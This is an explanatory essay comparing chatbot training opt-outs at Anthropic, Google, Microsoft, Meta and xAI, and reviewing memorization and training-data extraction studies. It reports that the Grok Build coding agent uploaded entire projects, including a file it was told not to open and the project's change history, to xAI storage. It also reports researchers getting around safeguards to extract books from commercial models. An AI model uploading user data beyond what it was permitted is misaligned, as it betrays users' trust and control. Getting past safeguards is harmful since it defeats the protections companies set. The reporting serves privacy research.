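Without the exception, fraudsters could keep their methods out of the training data for Anthropic's misuse detectors by opting out. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve real misuse, such as writing scam messages. Suppose also that one in five ordinary users has opted out, but four in five misusers have, because they have more to hide. If Anthropic had to respect every opt-out, it could train its detectors on only 20 of those 100 conversations. Those 20 would also come disproportionately from careless or inexperienced misusers, so the detectors would be worst at catching the careful, experienced ones, who most need to be caught.

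Imitation scam messages, whether written by staff or generated by the thousands with other models, tend to reflect the kinds of misuse their authors already know about, but developers can find new tricks in real conversations. Flagged chats also include the detector's mistakes. To stop a detector from flagging nurses who ask about overdoses, a developer needs examples of nurses it has flagged.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains why the company needs to look at many chats together. Some attacks can't be detected from a single request, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. This is a good reason to store conversations for a while and compare them, but a weaker reason to train on them, since software can spot hundreds of near-identical requests without being trained on them.

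Critics of the exception can use the same imaginary million conversations to argue that even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose it catches 95 of the 100 misuse conversations and wrongly flags only one in every thousand innocent ones. It would then flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, more than nine in ten of all those flagged. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a detector looks for something rare. Human reviewers can remove some of the innocent conversations before training, but only by reading them.

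The innocent chats that a detector flags tend to come from people who mention poison, weapons, drugs, abuse or suicide for ordinary or painful reasons. If the tenant, wanting to keep the child safe, asks which mould cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, a crude detector may misclassify the question as a request for a chemical weapon. The exception thus tends to reach the conversations that opted-out users would most want to keep private.

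The tenant may not notice when a classifier flags a chat, whereas someone who rates an answer has to press a button. Anthropic doesn't commit on its help pages to telling the tenant about a flag, and they can't dispute one they don't know about.

Anthropic treats its business customers differently. In June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' storage for its strongest models, even for organisations that had previously arranged for it to store nothing. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it promised not to train new Claude models on that data or use it for anything other than safety. It then offered a further concession, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the customer can hold the stored data and receives the alerts when Anthropic's detectors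 flag something, while nobody at Anthropic reads them. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

Not all of this would work for consumers. Anthropic can safely tell a bank's security team that an employee set off an alert, but a fraudster told about an alert would learn which wording to avoid. Anthropic could reduce that problem by telling users about a flag only months later, or by publishing how many opted-out users' chats it trains on each year. The promise about new Claude models would be much easier to extend to consumers, because it wouldn't help misusers and Anthropic has already written it for business customers.

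People who misuse Claude may opt out of training, which is a strong reason for Anthropic to train detectors on opted-out conversations. It isn't a reason to train a general-purpose chatbot on them. The exception on the help page is therefore reasonable, but the broader one in the terms goes further than this argument justifies.

### How much Claude could learn this way

If Anthropic trains only its detectors on flagged chats, Claude learns nothing directly from opted-out users by this route. The detectors are also unlikely to leak what someone wrote, since a classifier normally outputs a score or a label. Some of Anthropic's detectors are language models adapted for the job, which may be all the company meant by "internal generative models". Those could in principle repeat something they had memorized, but only to Anthropic's own staff and software.

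Safety classifiers still affect what everyone gets from the chatbot. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, and Anthropic found that the two scored about the same on tests where Fable 5's classifiers weren't triggered. Where they were triggered, Fable 5 scored about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If flagged chats from opted-out users affect when the classifiers are triggered, those users have changed the product without changing the underlying model. The purpose of the exception is to allow this influence, which could be substantial.

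On the broadest reading of the terms, Anthropic could add flagged chats to Claude's own training. Of the imaginary million chats, the detector would flag about 200 innocent ones and about 76 involving misuse from people who had opted out. Nearly 800,000 chats would be eligible for training without the safety-review exception. If the flagged chats were spread evenly through training, they would have almost no effect on how Claude writes letters or explains tax forms.

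Developers would most likely concentrate the flagged chats in the training that teaches Claude when to refuse, and in a small training set on that subject a few hundred realistic examples could matter. Opted-out users as a group might then slightly change which dangerous questions Claude answers, but any one user's effect would be too small to detect. The remaining concern for that user is memorization, because flagged chats are more likely than most to contain something the user would hate to see repeated.

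The feedback exception probably adds more material from opted-out users to Claude's training than the safety-review exception does. Anthropic names feedback as a source for Opus 5, and its terms let it use feedback however it chooses. For opted-out users who want Claude to learn as little as possible from them, the thumbs-up button is a bigger concern than the safety classifiers.

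## How Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok handle the same choice

ChatGPT and Claude users can refuse training and still keep their saved chats, but Gemini users can't. Meta AI has no training switch for American users. Microsoft's Copilot has two switches. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), has one setting in its own apps and another on the social network X. Two academic studies have compared rules like these across companies.

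### Two studies of what companies publish

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find anything else a user would see. They collected 28 documents, mostly in their May 2025 versions. They sorted the contents by hand into categories based largely on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

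The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence is least direct for Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot, Nova, that the company may review and keep interactions to improve its AI models, and their table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Almost every company described some practices only on secondary pages, and the researchers had to read six documents to learn OpenAI's rules. Companies generally excluded business customers from training by default.

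Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, using policies, help pages and on-screen warnings and settings collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. For each chatbot, Christakis recorded the default, how to opt out and what the user loses by doing so. Christakis left out Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products, so King and colleagues are the better source on those two.

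Christakis also found that training by default is the norm, although DeepSeek's documents are vague. DeepSeek tells users that they can opt out but doesn't clearly describe how. Christakis counted at least two companies, OpenAI and xAI, where rating one answer can override an opt-out. Google and Anthropic have feedback exceptions too, which brings the total to at least four.

In a small side test, Christakis asked each of the five chatbots how likely unpublished academic ideas were to leak to other users. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then conceded that training could in principle carry ideas from one user to another. Christakis warns that a chatbot's account of its own training is unreliable, so the answers show only what users are told when they ask.

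Neither study tested what companies do with chats. King and colleagues argue that when a company writes that it "may" train on conversations, readers should assume it does unless it says otherwise. This is sensible for a cautious user, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's official training summaries confirm it for those two companies. For the others, the published rules show only that chats are eligible for training. Both studies also recorded the rules at a single point in time, and several have since changed.

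### Gemini ties training to chat history

Gemini's setting is called Keep Activity and is on by default for adults. While it is on, Google saves chats to the user's account and may train on them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), when a user turns it off, future chats don't appear in the account's activity, and Google doesn't train its models on them unless the user sends feedback.

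Turning off Keep Activity limits what Gemini can do. Google stores the chat for 72 hours and uses only the last 24 hours of it when replying, so someone who returns a week later to revise a letter has to start again. According to Google's page about managing activity, Gemini also loses access to Gmail, Google Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and several other services. Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that can carry out tasks in a web browser, works only when Keep Activity is on.

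Google could separate chat history from training, as OpenAI already has. An agent may need to store login details to do its job, but storing them doesn't require training on them. Bundling the two does help people who want as little stored as possible, since one click stops both training and long-term storage. Someone who wants a working archive and no training is worse off. They can only keep the setting on and use Gemini's temporary chats, which Google doesn't train on, for anything sensitive.

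Turning the setting off in Gemini affects only future chats. To keep older conversations out of training too, a user can choose "Turn off and delete activity" instead of "Turn off". This doesn't delete chats that human reviewers have already seen, because Google disconnects those from the account and may keep them for up to three years.

Keep Activity also covers chats that users import from other AI companies' chatbots. Google treats them like any other saved activity, including for training. If the tenant had opted out of training at OpenAI and then moved two years of ChatGPT conversations to Gemini, Google could train on those conversations without OpenAI breaking its promise.

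Google's feedback exception may cover more than OpenAI's, which applies to the conversation containing the rated answer. When a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects context that includes "the last 24 hours of your chats" and any uploads and connected-app data in them. If that phrase means every chat from the past day, a user who gives a dinner recipe a thumbs up could also send Google a separate conversation from that morning about a child's asthma.

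When Keep Activity is off, people may still read chats, but only to protect Google, its users and the public. In the part of the notice on its legal grounds in Europe, Google says such protection includes "updating safety classifiers and model filters". Together, these passages seem to let Google use those chats to improve its misuse detectors, much as Anthropic's safety-review exception does for Anthropic. But Google also promises not to train "our AI models" on those chats, which suggests otherwise, since a classifier is usually an AI model too.

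### What anonymised data could still teach a model

Google's activity settings, including Keep Activity, "don't control processing of your chats to create anonymized data" for improving its services, and Google counts the models behind Gemini among those services. This would be consistent with Google's promise not to train on opted-out chats if the company no longer considers anonymised data to be anyone's chats.

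Google's notice doesn't describe the data, but the simplest possibility is counts. Suppose software reads a million chats and records that 2% ask for help with a letter to a landlord, and that in 40% of those the user asks for a firmer version. Nobody could identify a tenant from these figures. But Google could then pay people to write 5,000 firm letters and train the next Gemini on them, and the model would learn to write the firmer letters that those tenants had asked for.

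Google could also have a model read each chat and write a fictional one with the same structure, perhaps replacing the mould with a leaking roof and the child with a grandparent who has a bad chest. A model trained on many of these fictional chats would learn which facts people leave out at first and what sort of answer satisfies them. The amount of privacy this gives depends on how much the fictional chat differs from the original.

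European law treats data as anonymous only if it is no longer reasonably possible to work out who they are about, so removing names is often not enough. Google meets a demanding standard of this kind for location, where it stores only a general area larger than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Applying a similar minimum to everything it extracts from chats would exclude anything peculiar to one person, but Google hasn't said in the notice whether it does this.

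A version of Gemini built with such data from opted-out users would almost certainly contain no more information about any particular tenant than a version built without it, but it might still reflect much of what could be learned from tenants as a group. The exception therefore matters little to someone who opted out for fear that Gemini would repeat their address. It matters more to people who don't want to help build the product, and to groups that hope to withhold their knowledge by opting out together. If every nurse turned off Keep Activity, Google could still use counts to find that Gemini often fails on questions about doses, then hire nurses to write better answers.

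Small groups would be affected differently. If Google dropped any pattern shared by fewer than 1,000 people, it would learn nothing this way from a language with 500 Gemini users.

### Copilot has two switches and a question about reviewers

Copilot users who opt out of training keep their saved conversations and can leave personalisation on. To opt out fully, they have to turn off two switches, one for typed chats and one for voice, according to the how-to site Geek Rewind. If they turn off only the first, Microsoft can still train on their voice chats.

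Microsoft excludes more people from training by default than its rivals do. According to its privacy FAQ for Copilot, Microsoft doesn't train on conversations from users who are under 18 or not signed in, or from anyone in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam or mainland China. It also excludes Copilot use in Microsoft 365 apps such as Word, even on personal and family subscriptions. Microsoft may therefore train on the tenant's letter if it is drafted in the Copilot app, but not if it is drafted with Copilot in Word.

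These rules have changed in ways a user could easily miss. King and colleagues found in 2025 that Microsoft explicitly excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, but the current FAQ lists "the images or files you upload" among the data it trains on. When Microsoft first announced training on consumer data, it also said it wouldn't use data from the European Economic Area until further notice. The FAQ no longer lists that region as excluded, so users there who remember the announcement should check their training settings again.

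Going by the companies' own descriptions, Microsoft removes more from chats before training than OpenAI does. Microsoft says it removes names, contact details and "sensitive personal data", strips metadata from uploaded images and blurs faces. If its filter treats health as sensitive, it would remove the mention of the child's asthma as well as the address. Microsoft gives no figures in the FAQ for how often this works.

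The limits of Copilot's opt-out are least clear when people review conversations. Microsoft says that some conversations go to human reviewers "for product improvement and digital safety purposes", and that trained experts may review them to build and improve its models. It also says that users can't opt out of human review, and gives investigations of suspected rule-breaking as the reason. That justifies reading a suspicious chat from someone who has opted out of training, but not having an expert rate the same person's ordinary chats to improve Copilot.

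Microsoft promises to exclude opted-out chats from training, so it may well keep them away from reviewers who work on improving models, but it doesn't say so in the FAQ. If reviewers do see those chats, a model could learn from them indirectly, through the reviewers' judgements of which answers were good.

Microsoft says its training data also includes de-identified Bing searches, news reading on MSN and interactions with ads. It says it makes an exception for users who have opted out, but it describes the opt-out only in terms of conversations with Copilot. Users therefore can't tell whether turning off both switches also keeps their Bing searches out of the training data.

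### Meta AI's rules depend on the country

Meta has offered no general training opt-out to users in the United States. Briceño (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined a post on X that had told 1.6 million viewers how to opt out. The form it recommended was for reporting answers in which Meta's AI had revealed someone's personal information, so people who filled it in may have wrongly believed that they had opted out. Briceño also found that the post wrongly claimed Meta would feed private messages to its AI. Meta says it trains on public posts and on conversations with its chatbot, but not on private messages between people.

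An American user of Meta AI can still keep a chat out of later training by deleting it. According to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), Meta said it wouldn't use deleted conversations or public posts for future training. This protection is clumsy because the user loses the record and has to remember to delete each chat, which may already have been used in training. Users also have a privacy reason to delete sensitive chats. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

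*Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), explains that from 27 May 2025 Meta planned to train on the public posts, photos and comments of adult users in Europe, including old ones. These users can object without giving a reason, but the objection affects only future training and doesn't cover what other people post. If the tenant objects but a sister publicly posts a photo of the tenant's mouldy living room, Meta may train on the photo unless the sister objects too.

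Sources conflict on whether an objection also covers conversations with Meta's chatbot. The Hamburg authority says that Meta trains on these conversations and users cannot object. But in a copy of its European objection form saved in July 2025, Meta promises to leave out both public information and "your interactions with AI at Meta features". The form is better evidence of what Meta has promised, although this copy comes from a personal website and Meta may have changed the wording. It is safest for European users to file the objection, check the confirmation email for any mention of AI interactions, and keep the email.

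Refusing to let Meta train on chats doesn't stop it from using them in other ways. In December 2025 Facebook brought conversations with Meta AI under its main privacy policy and began using them to personalise content and ads, as Naidu explained in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025). Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may start to see ads for hiking boots.

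In 2026 Meta introduced Incognito Chat, which it says processes messages in a secure environment that even Meta can't access, as Good Morning America reported. If that is true, Meta couldn't train on these conversations, which is stronger protection than an opt-out setting. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that Meta's announcement includes no separate policy on training, and that a security firm had questioned whether the system that lets outsiders check Meta's claim was working properly. The firm didn't find that Meta could read the chats.

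### Grok has two settings, and its coding tool uploaded files anyway

Grok's training setting is on by default, and its location depends on where a person uses Grok. In the Grok app and on its website, the setting is called "Improve the model". On X, it is a box in the privacy settings. A person who uses Grok in both places has to review both settings.

X's training checkbox covers both a user's public posts and their chats with Grok, so users can't allow training on one but not the other. Christakis notes that in January 2026 X revised its terms to count prompts and answers as user "Content", which X may use "for any purpose", including training. The checkbox may still work as X describes, since a company can hold a broad licence and promise not to use part of it. But X could remove the checkbox later without having to ask users for new permission.

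As at OpenAI and Anthropic, feedback is an exception to the opt-out. In its FAQ, xAI (2025) says that it may train on feedback from users who have opted out. X's help page extends this to the whole conversation. Christakis found that X gives this warning on the help page but not beside the box where users make the choice.

All these rules come from the companies themselves, but in a rare case an outsider tested what Grok's software did. Grok Build is a coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer and sends material to a model on the company's servers. In July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), a researcher publishing as cereblab recorded what the program sent. In one test on a 12-gigabyte project, the model's work required about 192 kilobytes of traffic. Grok Build also uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, roughly 28,000 times as much, through a separate channel to storage controlled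 by xAI.

The researcher had also planted a file containing a unique marker and told the agent not to open it. The intercepted upload included that file and the project's full history of changes, which can contain passwords that a programmer has since deleted from the current files. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tested in the same way, did not send a copy of the whole project.

Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop the uploads. The setting governs training, though, and the test showed only that xAI received and stored the files, which doesn't mean it broke its promise. This kind of test can't show whether xAI trained on the code, because outsiders can monitor data leaving a machine they control but not a training run on a company's servers.

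After the findings appeared, the uploads stopped without users installing an update, so the company had evidently changed something on its servers. A later version of the program still contained the upload code. Musk promised to delete all the data users had uploaded. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was still unclear how customers could verify the deletion, how many people the uploads had affected and whether anyone had looked at the files.

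### The settings side by side

People also try to avoid training by signing out, but the effect differs by company. Microsoft doesn't train on signed-out Copilot chats. xAI may keep signed-out Grok chats anonymously, and outside the EU and UK it offers some of these users no way to refuse training. A Google spokesperson told Briceño that people could keep their Gemini chats out of training by not signing in, but Google's notice says its Gemini rules don't apply to signed-out use, which falls under the company's general privacy policy. Temporary chat in Gemini is safer than signing out because Google explicitly promises not to train on it.

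The table covers personal accounts. Most of the rules date from 2026, while the evidence on Meta's training choices comes mainly from 2025.

| Chatbot | Default | What the switch covers | What survives it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | New chats | Chats with a rated answer; older chats | Nothing |
| Claude | On unless refused at sign-up or later | New chats, and stored chats in later training runs | Feedback; flagged chats; training already under way | Nothing |
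| Gemini | On for adults | Future chats | Feedback, with up to a day of chats; anonymised data; human review for protection | Saved chats, most connected apps and Gemini Agent |
| Copilot | On for signed-in adults in most countries | Future chats, with separate switches for text and voice | Human review | Nothing |
| Meta AI, United States | On | No switch; users can delete chats | Training that took place before deletion | The deleted chats |
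| Meta AI, Europe | On | Public posts and, according to Meta's form, AI chats | What other people post; past training | Nothing |
| Grok | On | New chats in Grok's apps; on X, public posts and Grok chats together | Feedback; signed-out use in some regions | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, but its policy allows training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

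## What extraction experiments show models keep from one person's data

The companies' rules determine which chats can be used for training. Once a company trains on a chat, the risk that the model will reveal it depends on how much of the chat the model retains. Companies publish little about this, but researchers have measured retention in models they trained themselves and have recovered long stretches of training text from commercial chatbots.

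### Memorization as a difference between two models

A model can finish a sentence from someone's letter because it retained that letter, or because thousands of other letters contain the same sentence. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, separated these cases with a definition that other researchers have since adopted:

memorization of an example = P(model gets it right when trained with it) − P(model gets it right when trained without it)

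Each P is a probability because chance affects the outcome of every training run. Feldman had in mind programs that label pictures. Suppose a program correctly labels an odd photo of a heron 95% of the time if the photo was in its training data and 15% of the time if it wasn't. The photo's memorization score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. For an ordinary photo of a pigeon, the figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives a score of 0.01, because the program could learn what it needed from other pigeon photos.

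This score measures the difference an opt-out makes to whether the model gets that one example right. Users get a model from the first group if the company trains on the tenant's letter, and one from the second if the tenant opts out and the company's software excludes the letter. Measuring the effect for someone with many chats would require comparing models trained with and without all of them.

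Feldman also proposed an explanation for why good models memorize. Real data contain a few common types of thing and many rare ones, some of which appear only once in the training data. A single example could be a fluke or the first of a type that will appear again. A program can't distinguish the two, so the best strategy is to memorize both. Feldman calculated the effect of not memorizing in a simple case with 50,000 examples, 50,000 possible types and ten labels. About 17% of the examples would be the only one of their type. The best possible program would have an error rate of about 15%, and a program that didn't fit the training data well would have a rate about 7 percentage points higher.

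If the same holds for chats, a model should retain little from a request for a birthday poem but is more likely to retain a question about a rare disease or an unusual court case. People with the most distinctive stories would then have the most to gain from opting out.

Measuring the score directly takes too much computation. It requires leaving out one example at a time and repeating the training many times to average out chance. For 50,000 examples, getting each score to within about 0.1 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores with far fewer runs. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the photos. Each photo was in the training data for roughly 1,400 models and missing for the other 600, so the same models gave estimates for every photo.

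About 32% of the ImageNet photos scored 0.3 or more. The researchers also looked for training photos that helped the model label other photos. For 1,462 test photos, nearly 3% of the test set, at least one training photo raised the chance of a correct label by 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these, only one training photo had such an effect, and the two photos usually looked alike. So one person's example can noticeably improve a model for someone else with a similar rare case, without measurably changing the model's average performance.

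### The same test for language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They scored a model on the share of a document's tokens it predicted correctly from the preceding words, rather than on whether it got a label right. For each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia), they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's counterfactual memorization is the average score of the roughly 100 models trained on it minus the average score of the roughly 300 that weren't.

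Of the news articles, 85% never scored above 0.2. High scorers included a press release in capital letters (0.65) and a soup recipe (0.58). A report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a stock-market notice built from a template scored 0.04. Tables, text in several languages and other unusual formats generally scored high, while news of specific events mostly scored in the middle. A chat that mixes pasted forms, names and a personal story resembles the high-scoring documents more than the stock-market notice.

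Among the roughly 38,000 articles that had near-duplicates in the collection, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39). This follows from how the score is defined, because a model trained without one copy can still learn the text from the others.

These models were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers made 60 passes through the training data, which encourages memorization. Companies make far fewer passes through a large corpus, so the scores don't carry over directly to ChatGPT or Claude. But *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the definition.

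Chance also has a large effect on comparisons between models trained with and without a document. Zhang and colleagues found that document rankings became stable only with about 100 to 200 models, so a company that trained just one pair would learn almost nothing about a single document.

### What makes a model repeat its training text

Most studies of large models use a simpler test, in which a researcher gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage as extractable if the model's most likely continuation matches the original exactly. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. The test needs only one model, but it can't show whether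 the model would have guessed the passage without training on it.

The researchers tested the GPT-Neo models, whose training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile, are public. They asked for the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, and found that three things mattered:

- **Size.** A model ten times as large reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but did so increasingly often as the number of copies grew.
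- **Context.** The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages when it got 50 tokens of the original to start from, and 65% when it got 450.

To check how much of this was guesswork, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. So GPT-Neo had memorized most of what it reproduced. The percentages are high because the researchers picked many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile as a whole.

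The effect of context limits what a stranger could extract from a model. They would probably need a good part of the tenant's letter already to recover the rest this way.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers got ChatGPT to output passages copied directly from its pretraining data, not from users' chats. The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) later put the rate at 150 times that of ordinary use. The post-training that made ChatGPT behave like an assistant had made it less likely to recite memorized text but had not removed that text from the weights.

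### What researchers have recovered from newer models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or so from the start of a book and then had it keep going. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, so short coincidences didn't inflate the results. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in their best runs:

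| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the settings differed from model to model. The researchers recovered nearly all of four books from Claude, including two still in copyright. But most of their attempts on the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less, even though they had mostly chosen books that an earlier study found an open model had heavily memorized. They notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, and the results are best read as proof that a commercial model can hold a whole book almost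 word for word.

Recovering random training text from chat models is harder. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), older methods succeeded in at most about 1.4% of attempts to extract 50 tokens word for word from post-trained open models, while a newer method reached 2.8% to 6.0%. Allowing a few mismatched tokens raised the newer method's success rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to between 17% and 19%, so counting only exact copies can miss much of what a model retains.

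The most relevant work on chats concerns post-training, the stage where companies are most likely to use them. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, an open model whose post-training data are public. The first stage of its post-training used 939,000 examples. The researchers had the model generate a million pieces of text and searched for the closest training example to each. Almost nothing matched when they compared spelling. When they used a second model to compare meaning, they found at least ten times as much memorized material, by their conservative estimate.

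In one case, the model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, working and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong answers. A standard test that compares spelling scored the pair at 0.70, too low to count as memorized, while the test that compares meaning scored it at 0.99. The looser meaning test is often the right one for privacy. If a chatbot told a stranger about the tenant's mould, landlord and asthmatic child, the tenant would hardly care that the wording had changed slightly.

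The looser test can also mistake general learning for memorization. A model that has seen thousands of arithmetic problems can write new ones that resemble an old one. Barbero and colleagues didn't train OLMo 2 without the example to see whether it would have produced the same thing anyway, so some of their close matches could reflect general learning. They found that a model was more likely to retain an example when similar ones appeared elsewhere in the data, which is consistent with either memorization or general learning.

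They also found that a model can memorise questions used in reinforcement learning. This is more surprising, because the training uses a reward signal to favour some answers over others and gives the model no text to imitate. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained this way on public maths questions, output some of them word for word. For some questions, the probability that the model would produce them rose from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. So a model might memorise parts of a chat even if a company uses it only as a prompt in this kind of training.

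The researchers then trained a second model on about 930,000 examples generated from the first. On most tests it did about as well as a model trained on the original data, but clearly worse at following instructions. Old chats could therefore have more than a faint influence on a successor trained on an older model's output, even if the user opts out in between.

The procedure depended on control over formatting that open-model users have but ChatGPT users normally don't. The researchers didn't test any closed models.

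### Planting private details on purpose

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted text in the training data before training, whereas the studies above started from finished models and looked for what they had retained. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and added invented biographies, book passages, test questions and chats. They chose at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because some items never went in, they could compare seen and unseen text within a single model. This gives much the same information as training separate models with and without an item, but takes far less computing.

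The biographies included a person's birthplace, university, birthday and email address. When the researchers gave most of a biography's facts and asked for a missing one, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus got it right nearly every time if the biography had appeared 16 times in its training data. When they gave only the name, accuracy fell sharply. A landlord who already knows a lot about the tenant could therefore extract more from a model than a stranger could, but would learn less that was new.

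On three standard tests, models answered more questions correctly if the question and answer had appeared just once in the training data. This effect appeared in an average over many questions, which is different from someone recovering one particular fact.

The planted chats came from a collection in which speakers had been given personas, such as a set of hobbies, and the researchers attached random usernames. Given a username, the models did no better than chance at picking that person's persona from ten options. Given a persona and ten usernames, the larger model picked the right username at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and that was for chats it had seen 64 times. So the model had formed a weak link between a person and what they had talked about, but only after far more repetition than an ordinary chat gets.

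In Hubble, the same number of copies left a weaker trace in the larger corpus, so adding other data dilutes what a model retains from one person. When the researchers planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. When they planted it only in the last quarter, the model retained more than if they had spread it throughout. Hubble covers only pretraining, but post-training comes last, so the model has less time to forget what it learns then.

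*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could reproduce much of it, and that larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, needed fewer.

### Why a famous book is a poor guide to a chat

A *Harry Potter* book is close to the ideal case for memorization. The text appears in several common training collections, and many other web pages quote it. Ahmed and colleagues also knew how it began and could check every word of the output against the original. But the tenant's letter probably occurs only once, and a stranger trying to extract it wouldn't know its first line or be able to tell the real letter from an invented one. De-identification would usually have removed the name and address as well.

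But a chat enters a much smaller pile of data than a web page does. The first stage of OLMo 2's post-training contained about 1.3 billion tokens, while its pretraining mix took up 22.4 terabytes, which is several trillion tokens. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would therefore make up a share of the post-training set thousands of times larger than its share of the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often something appears relative to the size of the corpus. Companies adjust the weights more gently in post-training, so the chat isn't thousands of times more likely to stay in the model, but the reassuring figures from pretraining may still be too low for chats.

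A chat can also end up in training data more than once. Mireshghallah and Li list an incident in which public links exposed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. If a web crawler collects such a page and other sites copy it, the conversation can reach many companies' pretraining data, even if the user opted out of training.

The closest published work to the tenant's situation may be *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). It concerns bots that help with tasks such as finding a restaurant. They train on short records of what each customer asked for, such as an expensive Chinese restaurant in the north of town. The researchers count a record as memorized if the model can reproduce part of it when given the rest, but not the conversation it came from. This is realistic because an attacker wouldn't have the conversation. But the bots learn to fill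 in a few fixed fields, so their training data is much more uniform than what people type into ChatGPT.

Outsiders still don't know how many users' chats a commercial model has memorized, or whether someone who didn't already know what a chat contained could recover it. The company could test this because it has the chats and can compare them with the model's output. Outside researchers would need either the training data or a user willing to publish a private chat for comparison. Membership inference, a statistical test that guesses whether a model was trained on a given example, also requires having the example.

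### One person among a billion conversations

Suppose a company trains a model on a billion conversations, and 200 of them, or one in five million, are the tenant's. Suppose also that the conversations together raise the model's win rate by 20 percentage points on a test of 10,000 comparisons with another model, which is 2,000 extra wins. If those wins are divided equally among the conversations, the tenant's share is 2,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.0004 of a win.

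Chance in which questions the test includes would move the result by about 50 wins either way, so around 125,000 people with 200 conversations each would have to opt out before the loss was that large. Equal division probably overstates the tenant's effect, because other people's requests for firmer letters would teach the model most of what the tenant's did. For an unusual subject, equal division could understate the effect, as with the ImageNet photos that each helped with one similar case.

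A model can, however, retain the tenant's phone number almost perfectly without changing in any way that a general test would detect. Whether it does depends much more on how often the number appears in the training data than on what share of the data the tenant supplied.

### A private detail that appears once or fifty times

A stranger might give the model the tenant's name and street and ask for the tenant's phone number. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiments. The model has almost no chance of giving the number if it appeared once in the training data, and a large chance if it appeared many times.

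| Where the number appears in the training data | Chance of getting it if the tenant allows training | Chance if the tenant opts out | Difference the opt-out makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the tenant's own chat | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 points |
| 50 times, all in the tenant's own chats | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| 50 times, once in the tenant's chat and 49 times elsewhere | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

In the second row, the tenant has drafted 50 letters to the landlord over a year and signed each with the same number. Opting out at the start would remove nearly all the risk. In the third row, the number is also on the tenant's old business website, which others have copied. The model is just as likely to reveal it, but opting out would hardly reduce the risk.

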